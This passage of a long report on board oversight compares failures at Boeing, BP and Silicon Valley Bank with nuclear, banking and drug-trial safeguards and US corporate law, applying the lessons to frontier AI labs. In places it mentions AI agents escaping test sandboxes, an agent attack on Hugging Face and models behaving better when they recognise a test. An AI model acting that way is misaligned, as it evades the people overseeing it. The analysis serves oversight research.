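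But the directors also had warnings from the government, so they did not depend entirely on managers. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, three times the average for similar banks, according to RegReport's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). In May 2022, supervisors had told the bank that its board's oversight, risk management and internal audit all had serious weaknesses, though each might have caught problems in the other two.

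The bank also lacked a chief risk officer while interest rates were rising. The post was vacant for roughly a year, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Fed Faults Itself, Silicon Valley Bank Executives for Collapse* (2023), or closer to eight months counting from April 2022, when the previous officer stepped back, to the appointment of a successor around the new year. Either way, the directors spent the most dangerous months without the executive whose main job was to explain the risks to them. Directors who specialized in interest rate risk might have managed without one, but others would have needed someone to explain that changing a model's assumptions does not reduce the risk in a bond portfolio.

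The risk committee of Silicon Valley Bank's board met 18 times in 2022, up from seven the year before, according to the bank's report to shareholders. But the extra meetings did not lead to a safer portfolio in time. The directors also approved executives' pay, and could easily have used it to encourage managers to control risk. Instead, pay depended on short-term profits and the share price, and The San Francisco Standard notes that none of it was tied to managing risk.

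The new chief risk officer had only a couple of months before the bank failed, so we can't tell from this case whether filling the post would have been enough. The case also shows that directors cannot assume a regulator will step in. The Federal Reserve found that its own supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was, and had not done enough about the weaknesses they did find. The Fed had an interest in blaming the bank's board, but its account is more believable because it admitted these failures.

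### The three boards against the five conditions

| Condition | Boeing, 2018–19 | BP, 2005 and 2010 | Silicon Valley Bank, 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Could have grounded the aircraft | Could have set rules for refineries and wells | Could have ordered a safer portfolio |
| Information | No regular reports on safety | Injury rates mistaken for a measure of explosion risk | Poor reports from managers, but clear warnings from supervisors |
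| Capacity | No committee responsible for aircraft safety | A committee, but too little expertise in process safety | An active risk committee, but no chief risk officer for much of 2022 |
| Independence | Mostly outside directors; alleged focus on production | Mostly outside directors; no obvious conflict | Mostly outside directors; executives paid for short-term profit |
| Staying power | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

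None of these boards tried to stop something dangerous and then had to give way, as OpenAI's board did in 2023, so the three cases can't show whether investors, staff or managers would have let a cautious decision stand. Directors may still have asked fewer questions because they expected resistance. But investigators found much more evidence that directors did not understand the danger than that they understood it and were afraid to act.

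All three companies had mostly outside directors, and BP and Silicon Valley Bank already had a relevant board committee, but these arrangements did not prevent the disasters. Boeing's experience after 2019 suggests that even a new safety committee can leave the flow of information below it largely unchanged.

### How far do these lessons apply to AI labs?

These cases were chosen because the boards failed, so like the public disputes at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, they leave out boards that quietly succeeded. Suppose 100 companies have a safety committee and 100 do not, and five in each group suffer a disaster. Investigators who studied only the ten disasters would find five boards without a committee and might well blame its absence, even though the committees made no difference. The cases show how oversight can fail, but not how often it fails or how much any one reform reduces the danger.

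After an aircraft has crashed, hindsight also makes the warning that mattered stand out from the hundreds that did not. Silicon Valley Bank is the case least affected by this problem, because supervisors could compare it with its peers. If its 31 warnings were three times the average, its directors could have known that their position was unusual before anything went wrong.

An AI lab's directors have no such comparison. Labs have no common list of open safety problems, and no regulator counts those problems. The dangers are also harder to measure. A bank can calculate what higher interest rates would cost it, and a refinery can count leaks and overdue inspections. A lab can test whether a model can break into a computer, but researchers have not agreed on how to estimate the probability of serious harm from the result.

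The record of accidents is also short, and parts of it go out of date quickly. A refinery's directors can learn little about the risk of an explosion from ten years without an accident, even though the equipment stays much the same. A lab may replace its best model within months, so its directors can learn even less about the new model from a year without an accident on the old one.

AI labs could easily make BP's mistake. Their equivalent of BP's injury figures would be the rate at which a public chatbot gives harmful answers, which is easy to track and worth reducing. That rate could improve every month while the lab tested far more dangerous versions in badly secured environments, as OpenAI did before the attack on Hugging Face.

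Near misses would be a better guide. Most of OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control during testing probably did little damage, and directors can learn from them as refinery managers learn from small leaks. But the count can mislead them. If a lab finds 20 escapes in 1,000 monitored test runs one quarter and 10 in 200 the next, the count has halved but the rate has risen from 2% to 5%. To notice this, the directors would have to ask how many runs the company monitored and how many it did not.

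## How do nuclear power, banking and drug trials support oversight, and does it work?

The directors of Boeing, BP and Silicon Valley Bank could have ordered a safer course, but most of them learned too little about the danger or had nobody to explain it to them. Nuclear power, banking and drug research each have an arrangement that helps with these problems. American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants, the largest banks have a risk officer who answers to the board as well as to the chief executive, and drug companies let outsiders see a trial's results before their own managers do. All three arrangements have also failed, in ways that an AI lab could repeat.

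### How nuclear plants inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants and push the weak ones to improve. They recognised that an accident at one plant would hurt them all, so each had a reason to care how the others operated. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), treats the self-regulation that followed as a surprising success.

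Much of the public detail about how INPO works comes from INPO itself. It appears in INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) and in a chapter INPO wrote for the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (May 2026), a report by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

An INPO team visits each plant about every two years. Full reviews, which alternate with smaller visits, usually involve 18 to 25 specialists, including some who work at other plants. They watch operators handle simulated emergencies, examine areas such as maintenance and radiation protection, and assess the plant's leaders. INPO then scores the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (margin of safety substantially reduced). The plant's chief executive hears the result at a private meeting, along with the team's hunches about problems that have not yet affected performance.

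Between visits, INPO's staff study data from every plant for early signs of decline. A plant that worries them gets more attention and, if necessary, a recovery plan. All this costs about $110 million a year, which the members pay. INPO has about 375 staff, some on loan from the industry, and expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

INPO does not routinely give its scores to a company's directors. It briefs the board if the company invites it to, and the directors can compare what they hear with the views of managers and the company's own oversight groups. If a company will not fix a serious problem, INPO's chief executive raises it with the company's chief executive and, if that fails, with the board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. It had never suspended a member by 2007, but doing so would have made it harder for the company to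 get insurance. Poor results can cost a company money long before suspension, because the industry's collective insurer considers INPO's evaluations when setting what members pay.

Rees describes how INPO put pressure on the board of the company that ran Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. The NRC shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the directors a damning assessment of the company's management, and its two most senior executives left in 1988. INPO had privately criticised the plant for years before the shutdown, but the directors seem to have acted only after the regulator had closed it and INPO had blamed the company's executives.

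INPO keeps plant evaluations confidential, although it must make sure the NRC hears about breaches of federal rules. Staff will probably speak more frankly if their words are unlikely to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, but outsiders cannot check whether a score was fair. Directors who don't ask for a briefing may also know less about their plant than its insurer does.

Plants also have a committee of specialists that reviews safety questions. The Online Ethics Center explains in a teaching case that a group brings more knowledge than one person, but only if its leader encourages members to voice their concerns. The regulator, the NRC, also keeps at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant. In March 2026 it cut routine inspection hours by an estimated 38%, citing the industry's consistently strong performance, but kept the resident inspectors (NRC, 2026). The following month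 the Union of Concerned Scientists, in *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), objected to the end of the agency's mock terrorist attacks, which tested plants' security. If the critics are right about the regulator's independence, INPO's private inspections will matter more, but INPO will also have a weaker regulator to back it up.

### Did inspection make the plants safer?

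The industry improved. According to INPO, a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of the electricity it could have at full power, and its reactor shut down automatically about six times a year. By 2007, the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Radiation exposure and accidents among workers had both fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

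It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because every American nuclear plant belonged to it, leaving no similar plants for comparison. In *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), the industry's trade body, NEI, credits INPO along with a strong regulator, the companies' own safety cultures and a shift towards regulating the largest risks.

Most of these improvements also made money, because a plant that runs without interruption sells more electricity. That made it easier for chief executives to accept INPO's advice. A harder test comes when the safe choice is to shut down a plant that is earning money, as it was at Davis-Besse.

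### What everyone missed at Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through 6.63 inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the high-pressure coolant. The lining wasn't designed for that, but it held and nobody was hurt. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, called the incident the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

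Davis-Besse's coolant contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Coolant had leaked through cracks in the nozzles that run through the reactor vessel's lid. The water turned to steam and left the acid behind. Engineers expected dry acid crystals to do little harm, but tests had shown that acid in solution could eat away about four inches of steel a year, even when the leak was too small for a plant's instruments to measure. Some NRC staff knew of those tests, but most did not, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002).

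Inspectors had found cracks of this kind at a French plant in 1991. The American industry studied the danger and concluded in 1993 that staff would notice a leak long before it did serious damage, and the NRC agreed. In 2001, after inspectors found cracks of a more dangerous kind at Oconee, a South Carolina plant similar in design to Davis-Besse, the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor in the spring. The NRC began preparing an order to shut the plant, but then let it run with extra precautions until 16 February 2002, almost seven weeks past the date it had asked for.

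By then, there had been evidence of corrosion since at least 1998, according to Nuclear Engineering International's report on the NRC's inspection. During a shutdown in 2000, one of the NRC's resident inspectors saw a picture, later published by GAO, of rust and boric acid on the reactor. His presence on site was no help if he didn't know that the picture showed something dangerous.

INPO's score for Davis-Besse is secret, but INPO wrote in 2007 that no plant had received a 5, the lowest score, for more than a decade. Davis-Besse therefore did not receive a 5 while its reactor lid was corroding. INPO may still have given it a poor score or criticised its management, but directors could not have learned from the score alone that the plant was close to a major accident.

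The NRC's task force concluded that the damage was preventable. It found that the plant, the regulator and the industry had not followed up on earlier leaks elsewhere, that FirstEnergy had not made sure safety problems got enough attention, and that the regulator had not connected the information it had. A confidential INPO report that leaked to the *New York Times* was blunter. It blamed FirstEnergy for putting production ahead of safety and warned that other companies might be doing the same, according to *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (Schaefer, 2002).

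The plant's own staff, a federal inspector and INPO all watched over it. But the industry and the NRC both assumed that a dangerous leak would be obvious, so when that assumption was wrong, their checks were likely to fail together. If the three had instead missed serious faults independently, at a rate of 20% each, all three would have missed fewer than 1% of them (0.2^3 = 0.008). An AI lab's checks could also fail together if its staff, its outside evaluators and its safety committee all assumed that a model behaves the same way when it knows it is being tested.

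Nuclear companies were much better at learning from the mistake. INPO recommended that every plant discuss the case with its managers, assess its own respect for safety and resolve any unexplained unusual signs. It then checked that every plant had acted. From 2003 it also sent specialist teams to look for leaks of this kind. The NRC fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million. It was not satisfied that the company had fixed its organisational problems until 2009, after NRC inspectors had reviewed 20 independent assessments of the plant.

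Nuclear companies must send INPO a first report of the most urgent events within six working days, and INPO decides whether the rest of the industry must act. AI labs have no comparable way to ensure they learn from one another's near misses. If, as California's lawsuit alleges, OpenAI did not publicly disclose most of its losses of control in testing, a rival lab could have run the same kind of test without hearing about the danger.

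### Banks: risk staff who answer to the board

After the 2008 financial crisis, American law required large banks to give their boards specialist help with risk. Under the Federal Reserve's Regulation YY, as revised in 2019, a bank's parent company with at least $50 billion in assets must have a board risk committee. If the company has $100 billion or more, that committee must deal only with risk. An independent director must chair the committee, and at least one member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex financial firm. The committee must meet at least quarterly.

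A company with at least $100 billion in assets must also have a chief risk officer who reports directly to both the committee and the chief executive. The officer's pay must be consistent with assessing risks honestly, so a bonus based mainly on sales would be hard to justify. In 2018, Congress raised the asset threshold at which a bank needs a risk committee from $10 billion to $50 billion, and the thresholds may change again.

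Suppose a bank's traders want to double a profitable but risky investment and the chief executive agrees. A risk officer who answers only to the chief executive can object but be overruled. An officer who also reports directly to the board's risk committee can show the directors the figures and explain why they are worrying. The officer's job then includes telling directors what the chief executive might prefer to leave out. This arrangement doesn't help when the post is empty, as it was at Silicon Valley Bank for much of 2022.

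In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli tested whether banks with stronger risk departments had lower risk. They studied just over 70 of the largest listed American bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010 and scored the strength of each one's risk management. The score depended on factors such as whether the bank had a chief risk officer, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. They measured risk mainly by how far a bank's shares fell on its worst days of the year.

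Banks with stronger risk management before the crisis had fewer bad loans and smaller extreme losses during it, and their shares performed better. Over the whole period, a higher risk-management score was also followed by lower risk the next year. This is encouraging, but it does not prove that the risk officers prevented the losses. A cautious bank might both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, so forcing a reckless bank to create the post might achieve much less.

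In *The Credit Crisis around the Globe* (2012), Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz compared the share returns of large banks in many countries from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks whose boards were more shareholder-friendly by conventional measures had significantly lower returns, possibly because their directors had encouraged risks that shareholders liked before the crisis and regretted afterwards.

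Here too, the banks may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure, and a single crisis may not be typical. The study also measured losses to shareholders, not depositors or taxpayers. Even so, the boards that looked best by the usual standards did not protect even their own shareholders, which casts doubt on the idea that ordinary good governance is enough to control extreme risks. The two studies suggest that a frontier lab should worry less about whether its board meets a stock exchange's definition of independence and more about whether someone with expertise and a secure job briefs the board.

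### Drug trials: deciding beforehand when to stop

A company testing a new drug usually doesn't know during the trial which patients are taking it and which a placebo. This stops doctors and managers from influencing the results. But somebody has to know if the drug is killing people, so large trials with serious risks often have an independent data monitoring committee. Its members are typically a few doctors and a statistician who do not work for the company. At agreed points in the trial, a separate statistician shows them the results for each group. The committee can recommend continuing, changing or stopping the trial, but the company makes the final decision.

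The committee and the company agree on what would justify stopping the trial before the committee sees any results. A simple rule might be to stop if the difference in death rates is more than three standard errors. A standard error measures how much a result is likely to vary by chance.

Suppose 90 of 1,000 patients taking a heart drug have died, compared with 60 of 1,000 taking a placebo. The death rates are 9% and 6%, or 7.5% overall. The standard error of the difference is √(0.075 × 0.925 × 2/1,000), or about 1.2 percentage points. The difference of 3 points is about 2.5 standard errors, so the trial would continue under the rule. With 96 deaths in the drug group instead of 90, the difference would reach three standard errors and the committee would recommend stopping.

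The rule is strict enough to let a trial continue after 30 extra deaths because the committee looks at the results several times, and every look is another chance to be misled by luck. If it used the usual 5% standard for statistical significance at each of five looks, it would have about a 14% chance of stopping a trial of a drug that did nothing. Many committees accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit. They can also recommend stopping before the results reach the limit.

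These committees can persuade a company to end a trial even when doing so is very expensive. In December 2006 Pfizer ended a trial of torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug, on its committee's advice. Of about 15,000 patients in the trial, 82 taking the drug had died, compared with 51 in the other group. Pfizer had spent about $800 million developing the drug, and its shares fell by about a tenth on the next trading day. The company could legally have ignored the advice, but it would have had to explain to regulators, doctors and patients why it was still giving people the drug.

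Seeing results first is not much help to a committee that is too ready to explain away alarming ones. In late 1999 the committee for a trial of Merck's painkiller Vioxx learned that 79 patients taking it had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 taking an older painkiller, according to NPR's *Timeline: The Rise and Fall of Vioxx* (2007). The committee had the information it needed but let the trial continue. One explanation at the time was that the older drug protected the heart, which would have made Vioxx look dangerous by comparison. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after another trial had linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

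### Which of these protections do AI labs have?

Nuclear inspection gives a company's leaders an outside view of their plants and is backed by a body that can raise the company's costs if safety is poor. Banking rules give directors an expert on the staff who has some protection from the chief executive. In drug trials, people with no stake in the product see the results first and apply rules that everyone accepted before there was money to lose. The table compares these features with what is publicly known about three frontier labs, any of which may also have private arrangements.

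| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee for the main danger | Has one, with power to halt releases | Partly: a new committee with unclear powers | Partly: Alphabet's risk committee covers the whole group |
| Information that bypasses managers | Partly: full findings from one six-week outside assessment | Partly: outside evaluators on site, with no known duty to brief directors | Mostly lacks: only the staff reports that California law requires |
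| Risk officer who also answers to the board | Lacks: executives appoint the safety advisers | Partly: an officer who sends reports to the board but decides with the chief executive | None known |
| Stopping rules set beforehand | Partly: danger levels, but unfinished rules for the highest | Partly: danger levels, but no longer a firm pledge to pause | Partly: danger levels in its own safety framework |
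| Industry body that can make poor safety expensive | Lacks | Lacks | Lacks |

OpenAI has the strongest board committee of the three labs, but no known officer whose job is to keep it informed. The committee could easily fix this by appointing a chief risk officer, setting that person's pay and requiring its consent for any dismissal. The officer could then read every incident report and bring the worst to the directors the same day. Anthropic could do something similar by giving its Responsible Scaling Officer a direct line to its new safety committee. Giving one officer enough influence would be harder at Google DeepMind, because Alphabet's directors also oversee several other large businesses.

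The labs' stopping rules are weaker than those in drug trials because they mostly describe what a model can do and leave managers to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. In June 2026 OpenAI's responders had to decide for themselves whether suspicious activity justified stopping a hacking test, and they advised that it didn't. A rule written before the test could have required a pause whenever an agent reached a system outside its sandbox.

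### Can this work without an agreed measure of safety?

One objection to copying these industries is that AI researchers have no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is, whereas drug researchers can count deaths in a trial.

INPO also started without an agreed measure for nuclear plants. In 1983 it began giving chief executives an overall assessment of each plant, based on its evaluations and the judgement of its team managers and senior staff. It added the score from 1 to 5 later. Nuclear companies helped to write the standards, and INPO has revised them many times since. Even without agreement on the probability of disaster, labs could start the same way, with experienced outsiders judging how well each lab secures its tests, investigates incidents and treats staff who raise concerns.

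Stopping rules can also use simple counts. Suppose a lab agrees to pause a series of tests if agents try to leave the sandbox in 3 or more of the first 100 monitored runs. If the true rate is 1%, the lab will pause unnecessarily about 8% of the time. If the true rate is 5%, it will pause about 88% of the time. The directors can decide whether an 8% chance of a false alarm is acceptable before anyone is under pressure to meet a launch date. For a more dangerous act, such as breaking into another company's systems, a single attempt should trigger a pause.

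Counting has a serious weakness in AI because a model, unlike a heart drug, may behave better when it recognises a test. Directors should therefore take little reassurance from low counts, but high counts are still a good reason to stop.

### Are there enough labs for peer review?

INPO had 27 members in 2007, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. If five labs inspected one another, every inspection team would consist of the lab's direct rivals. The inspectors might learn valuable secrets, go easy on a company that would soon be inspecting them, or be accused of using safety talks to limit competition. When INPO began, most electricity companies had their own territory and did not compete for customers. INPO reports that members have kept sharing safety information since some began competing, but they sell the same electricity and have fewer secrets to lose than AI labs.

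The labs could get round much of this by funding a permanent body with its own inspectors, who would be barred from working for a lab for some time after they leave. Researchers from rival labs could help write the standards without seeing one another's models. Having few companies might even make such a body easier to start, because five chief executives can meet in one room. Outside evaluators such as METR already do some of this inspection, but on terms each negotiates with the lab.

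The reason nuclear companies obey INPO would be harder to copy. They believed that one bad accident could end the business for all of them. An AI lab might instead expect to win customers after a rival's accident, unless the accident was bad enough to bring strict rules for everyone. INPO also has the backing of an insurer that charges more for poor results and a regulator that can shut a plant. When Peach Bottom's top executives left, its directors were facing both an NRC shutdown and criticism from INPO. An AI lab's directors who ignored a bad score from a peer body today would face neither a higher insurance bill nor the loss of a licence.

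## Who can hold directors to account if they fail?

No industry inspector or insurer disciplines an AI lab's directors, so anyone who wants to hold them to account has to use the law. Shareholders can sue them, attorneys general can act for the public in some cases, and regulators can seek penalties against the company. Most of these options are available only after something has gone wrong, and none lets an ordinary member of the public enforce a lab's mission against its board.

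### How Delaware courts judge directors

OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware's courts defer to directors by default. If the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in a decision, a judge will not ask whether it was wise. Company charters also usually free directors from paying damages for carelessness, so a shareholder who wants damages has to show something worse, such as disloyalty or bad faith.

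The duty of oversight is one way to hold directors to account. It comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company accused of paying doctors for referrals. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted it in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. Directors breach the duty if they make no attempt to set up a system for reporting central risks to them, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore it.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Leo Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, explained what a shareholder needs to get past the first stage. The case concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products spread listeria and killed three people. According to the complaint, managers received five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. The board's minutes recorded no discussion of listeria until after the first recall, in February 2015. The reports that did reach the directors were reassuring,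 including one in September 2014 that an outside sanitation audit had gone well.

The directors argued that Blue Bell had safety manuals, commissioned audits and underwent government inspections. Strine answered that this showed managers following routine rules, not the board trying to monitor food safety. The board had no committee for the subject, no regular time to discuss it and no rule that managers report on it.

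The shareholder also needed the right to sue on the company's behalf. An oversight claim belongs to the company, so the directors normally decide whether to bring it, and any damages go to the company. A shareholder can bring the claim only by showing that too few directors could decide impartially. At Blue Bell, he needed to cast doubt on the impartiality of eight directors, and the lower court found he had done so for only seven. The eighth was a former finance chief who owed his career to the chief executive's family. The lower court thought he was independent because he had once voted against the chief executive on a governance question, but Strine considered suing someone a much bigger step than voting against him.

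The shareholder won only the right to gather evidence and try to prove his case. Most claimants don't get that far because, as Strine noted, they usually have to concede that the board had some kind of system, such as a relevant committee, regular reports or outside auditors. Delaware's courts dismissed claims over deaths among General Motors' customers and over Citigroup's billions in subprime mortgage losses because the boards had systems, and the shareholders argued only that those systems should have been better. The law firm Jones Day stressed the unusual facts of the shareholder's case in *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), and still ranked such claims among the hardest to win.

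### What the duty would ask of a lab's board

Model safety would very probably count as a central risk at OpenAI or Anthropic. Strine called food safety "mission critical" at Blue Bell because the company depended on one product that customers had to trust. The two labs also depend on one kind of product, and both publish frameworks about the severe harm it could do. The argument is a little weaker for Alphabet, which has several large businesses, but a company can have more than one central risk.

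Delaware judges are more willing to fault directors who ignored signs of illegality than directors who misjudged a business risk. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own safety framework also breaks the law. A board that never checks whether staff follow the framework is therefore in a weaker position than it was when the lab might have described a dangerous model as a business risk.

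The labs' boards still have a good defence because they have oversight systems. OpenAI has its Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic has a safety and risk committee and quarterly updates on possible breaches of its policy. If nobody told OpenAI's directors about the agents' messages or the responders' advice before the attack on Hugging Face, the directors could say that they had made an effort and the system had failed. That defence will be harder to use again because the attack is now itself a warning, and a board that consciously did nothing about it would risk the other kind of breach.

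Two members of OpenAI's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, sit only on the board of the nonprofit Foundation, which has no shareholders, so a shareholder could not sue them as directors of the company. They answer for their oversight mainly to the attorneys general.

Directors do not breach their duty merely by knowingly accepting a risk. Suppose they read a full report that estimates a 2% chance of a serious hacking incident, question the staff who wrote it and approve the release. If the incident then happens, they have probably met their duty under Delaware law, even if most people outside the company would have rejected the risk. A shareholder would have a much stronger claim if the directors learned that staff had switched off legally required monitoring during a test and let the test continue to save time. Delaware law treats knowingly breaking the law as bad faith,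 even when it is profitable.

The law encourages directors to ask questions but sets few requirements for how they act on the answers. Asking about safety would have helped at Boeing, where the shareholders' claim was allowed to proceed largely because the board had no regular reporting on aircraft safety. The law offers less protection against a well-informed board that takes too much risk.

### What Delaware changed in 2025

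In March 2025 Delaware made it harder for shareholders to investigate and challenge directors. A shareholder who asks for records before suing can now normally get only formal ones, such as minutes and the papers that directors received. To get emails or text messages, the shareholder usually needs strong evidence that they are essential, unless the company lacks the formal records it should have.

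The Blue Bell shareholder could probably still have brought his case, because his best evidence was what the minutes left out. A shareholder who suspects that directors heard of a danger informally is worse off. Some of the most revealing evidence about the events of November 2023 at OpenAI was in text messages, which became public through a lawsuit that had already reached the evidence-gathering stage.

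Delaware also protected more deals between a company and its controlling shareholder. Such a deal is now generally safe from challenge if either a committee of disinterested directors or a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders approves it, provided they are properly informed. Previously, the controller needed both approvals to get the courts' full deference, but now only a deal to take the company private requires both. A shareholder with less than a third of the votes no longer counts as a controller unless they can elect most of the board or act with others. Neither Larry Page nor Sergey Brin alone has a third of the votes at Alphabet.

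These changes could affect safety indirectly if a founder wanted to move a lab's chips, staff or models to another company he owned, where the lab's safeguards would not apply. They do not govern Elon Musk's SpaceX, which moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024. Texas lets listed companies require shareholders to hold as much as 3% of the shares before they can sue on the company's behalf. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that stake would be worth $45 billion.

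### What public benefit status adds

OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance profit against other interests. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses the sale of Twitter to explain what this allows. Musk offered far more than advisers thought the company was worth, so in Gadinis's view an ordinary company's directors would have breached their duties by refusing the offer, even if they thought he would run Twitter badly. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that worry against the price, as Boston 25 News reported in November 2026.

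The board of a lab that is a Delaware public benefit corporation can delay a model for safety reasons, but that legal form does little to force it to. Under Delaware law, directors meet their duty to balance shareholders' interests with those of the public if their decision is informed, free of conflicts and not one that every person of sound judgement would reject. Two boards could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same test results and both comply.

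Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, and only if they own enough shares. They need 2% between them, or $2 million worth at a listed company if that is less. At Anthropic's price of $88.91 on its second day of trading, $2 million was about 22,500 shares, so three employees with 10,000 shares each could have sued together. At OpenAI, which is unlisted, the Foundation and Microsoft easily meet the 2% threshold, but most employees and small investors do not.

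A successful claim would usually not cost the directors money either. Unless the charter provides otherwise, Delaware does not treat a failure to balance as bad faith or disloyalty when deciding whether directors must pay damages. The shareholder could still ask a judge to order the board to do the balancing. People harmed by a model cannot sue over the balancing, although they may be able to sue the company over the injury.

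Shareholders are an odd choice to enforce a public mission, because they are the people most likely to gain when the board neglects it. Some might still sue, such as employees who own shares and worry about safety, or campaigners, who could buy $2 million worth of Anthropic stock. They would need evidence of what the directors considered, which the 2025 rules on records have made harder to get.

Anthropic's trust can act without going to court, though it may not be able to remove a majority of the directors. Gadinis told Boston 25 News that once the company is listed, its incentive to be open could be as powerful as its other mechanisms, because investors will keep asking questions and securities law requires answers to some of them. That may produce more information, but investors may ask more about revenue than about safety measures such as sandboxes.

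### What did *Musk v. Altman* decide?

Enforcing a charity's mission is different, because nobody owns a charity. Until 1964, only California's attorney general could sue there to enforce a charitable trust, meaning property given for a particular charitable purpose. The state's Supreme Court then allowed trustees and others with a "special interest" to sue as well, partly because an attorney general cannot police every charity. It did not let the general public sue, because it wanted to protect charities from harassment.

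Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He argued that he gave it on condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and share its technology openly. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that a donor in his position could sue, according to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). She relied on a 2005 case in which a donor endowed a professorship and the university did not appoint someone who met the conditions. She left for trial the question of whether Musk had attached any conditions to his gifts.

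According to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, a win for Musk could have forced OpenAI and Microsoft to give the nonprofit up to $150 billion. Musk also wanted Sam Altman and Greg Brockman removed and the for-profit company dismantled.

On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives cut-off dates between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim, and the jury found that any harm to Musk occurred before them. Musk had argued that the breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 removed OpenAI's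 caps on profit, according to the Daily Journal. He said he would appeal.

Musk's case against OpenAI did not settle whether the company had betrayed its mission. Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, concluded that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's purpose. The time limit for suing is a particular problem when a mission changes gradually. A donor may have too little to complain about after the first small change, but may be too late to sue by the time the change is obvious.

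The judge's earlier ruling may matter more to other donors than the verdict does. The judge held that a donor who attached a purpose to a gift can enforce it, although a federal trial judge's reading of California law does not bind the state's courts. But the judge had dismissed Musk's attempts to sue on the nonprofit's behalf, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2026), so he could pursue only his own claims. Those claims concerned profit and openness. A donor who wanted to challenge the release of a dangerous model would need to have made safety a condition of the gift.

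### What can the attorneys general do?

The attorneys general of California and Delaware represent the public, so they do not have to prove a personal interest. They can investigate a charity, sue to stop a breach of its purpose and, in serious cases, ask a court to replace the people running it. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring such a claim, while Musk had three years to bring his main one.

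The attorneys general gained some practical powers from their 2025 agreements with OpenAI. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's leaders must meet regularly with the attorneys general's offices. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a cut in its own special voting rights. California can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. This last power may be the most useful for safety, since few state lawyers could interpret a test of a model's hacking ability without help.

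The notice rules mostly cover changes to OpenAI's structure. They would not have required OpenAI to tell either attorney general's office that it was about to restart its hacking tests on 7 July. An attorney general could ask about testing at a meeting but, like a director, would have to know what to ask.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has gone further with a lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face that seeks court-ordered changes as well as civil penalties. If he wins, a judge could order OpenAI to secure its tests in specific ways, which no shareholder is likely to achieve. The Foundation and the company, not the directors, would pay any penalties against them. Part of the Foundation's money is meant for charity, so a large penalty against it could hurt the public Bonta is trying to protect.

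Anthropic has no comparable agreement. It was never a charity, so neither attorney general had to approve its structure. Its public purpose depends on the trust, its shareholders and the laws that apply to every lab.

### What the newer laws ask of boards

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, including how they use internal governance to make sure staff follow it. The law does not require directors to approve the framework or a release. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, when it took in $17 billion.

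New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies on published frameworks and requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

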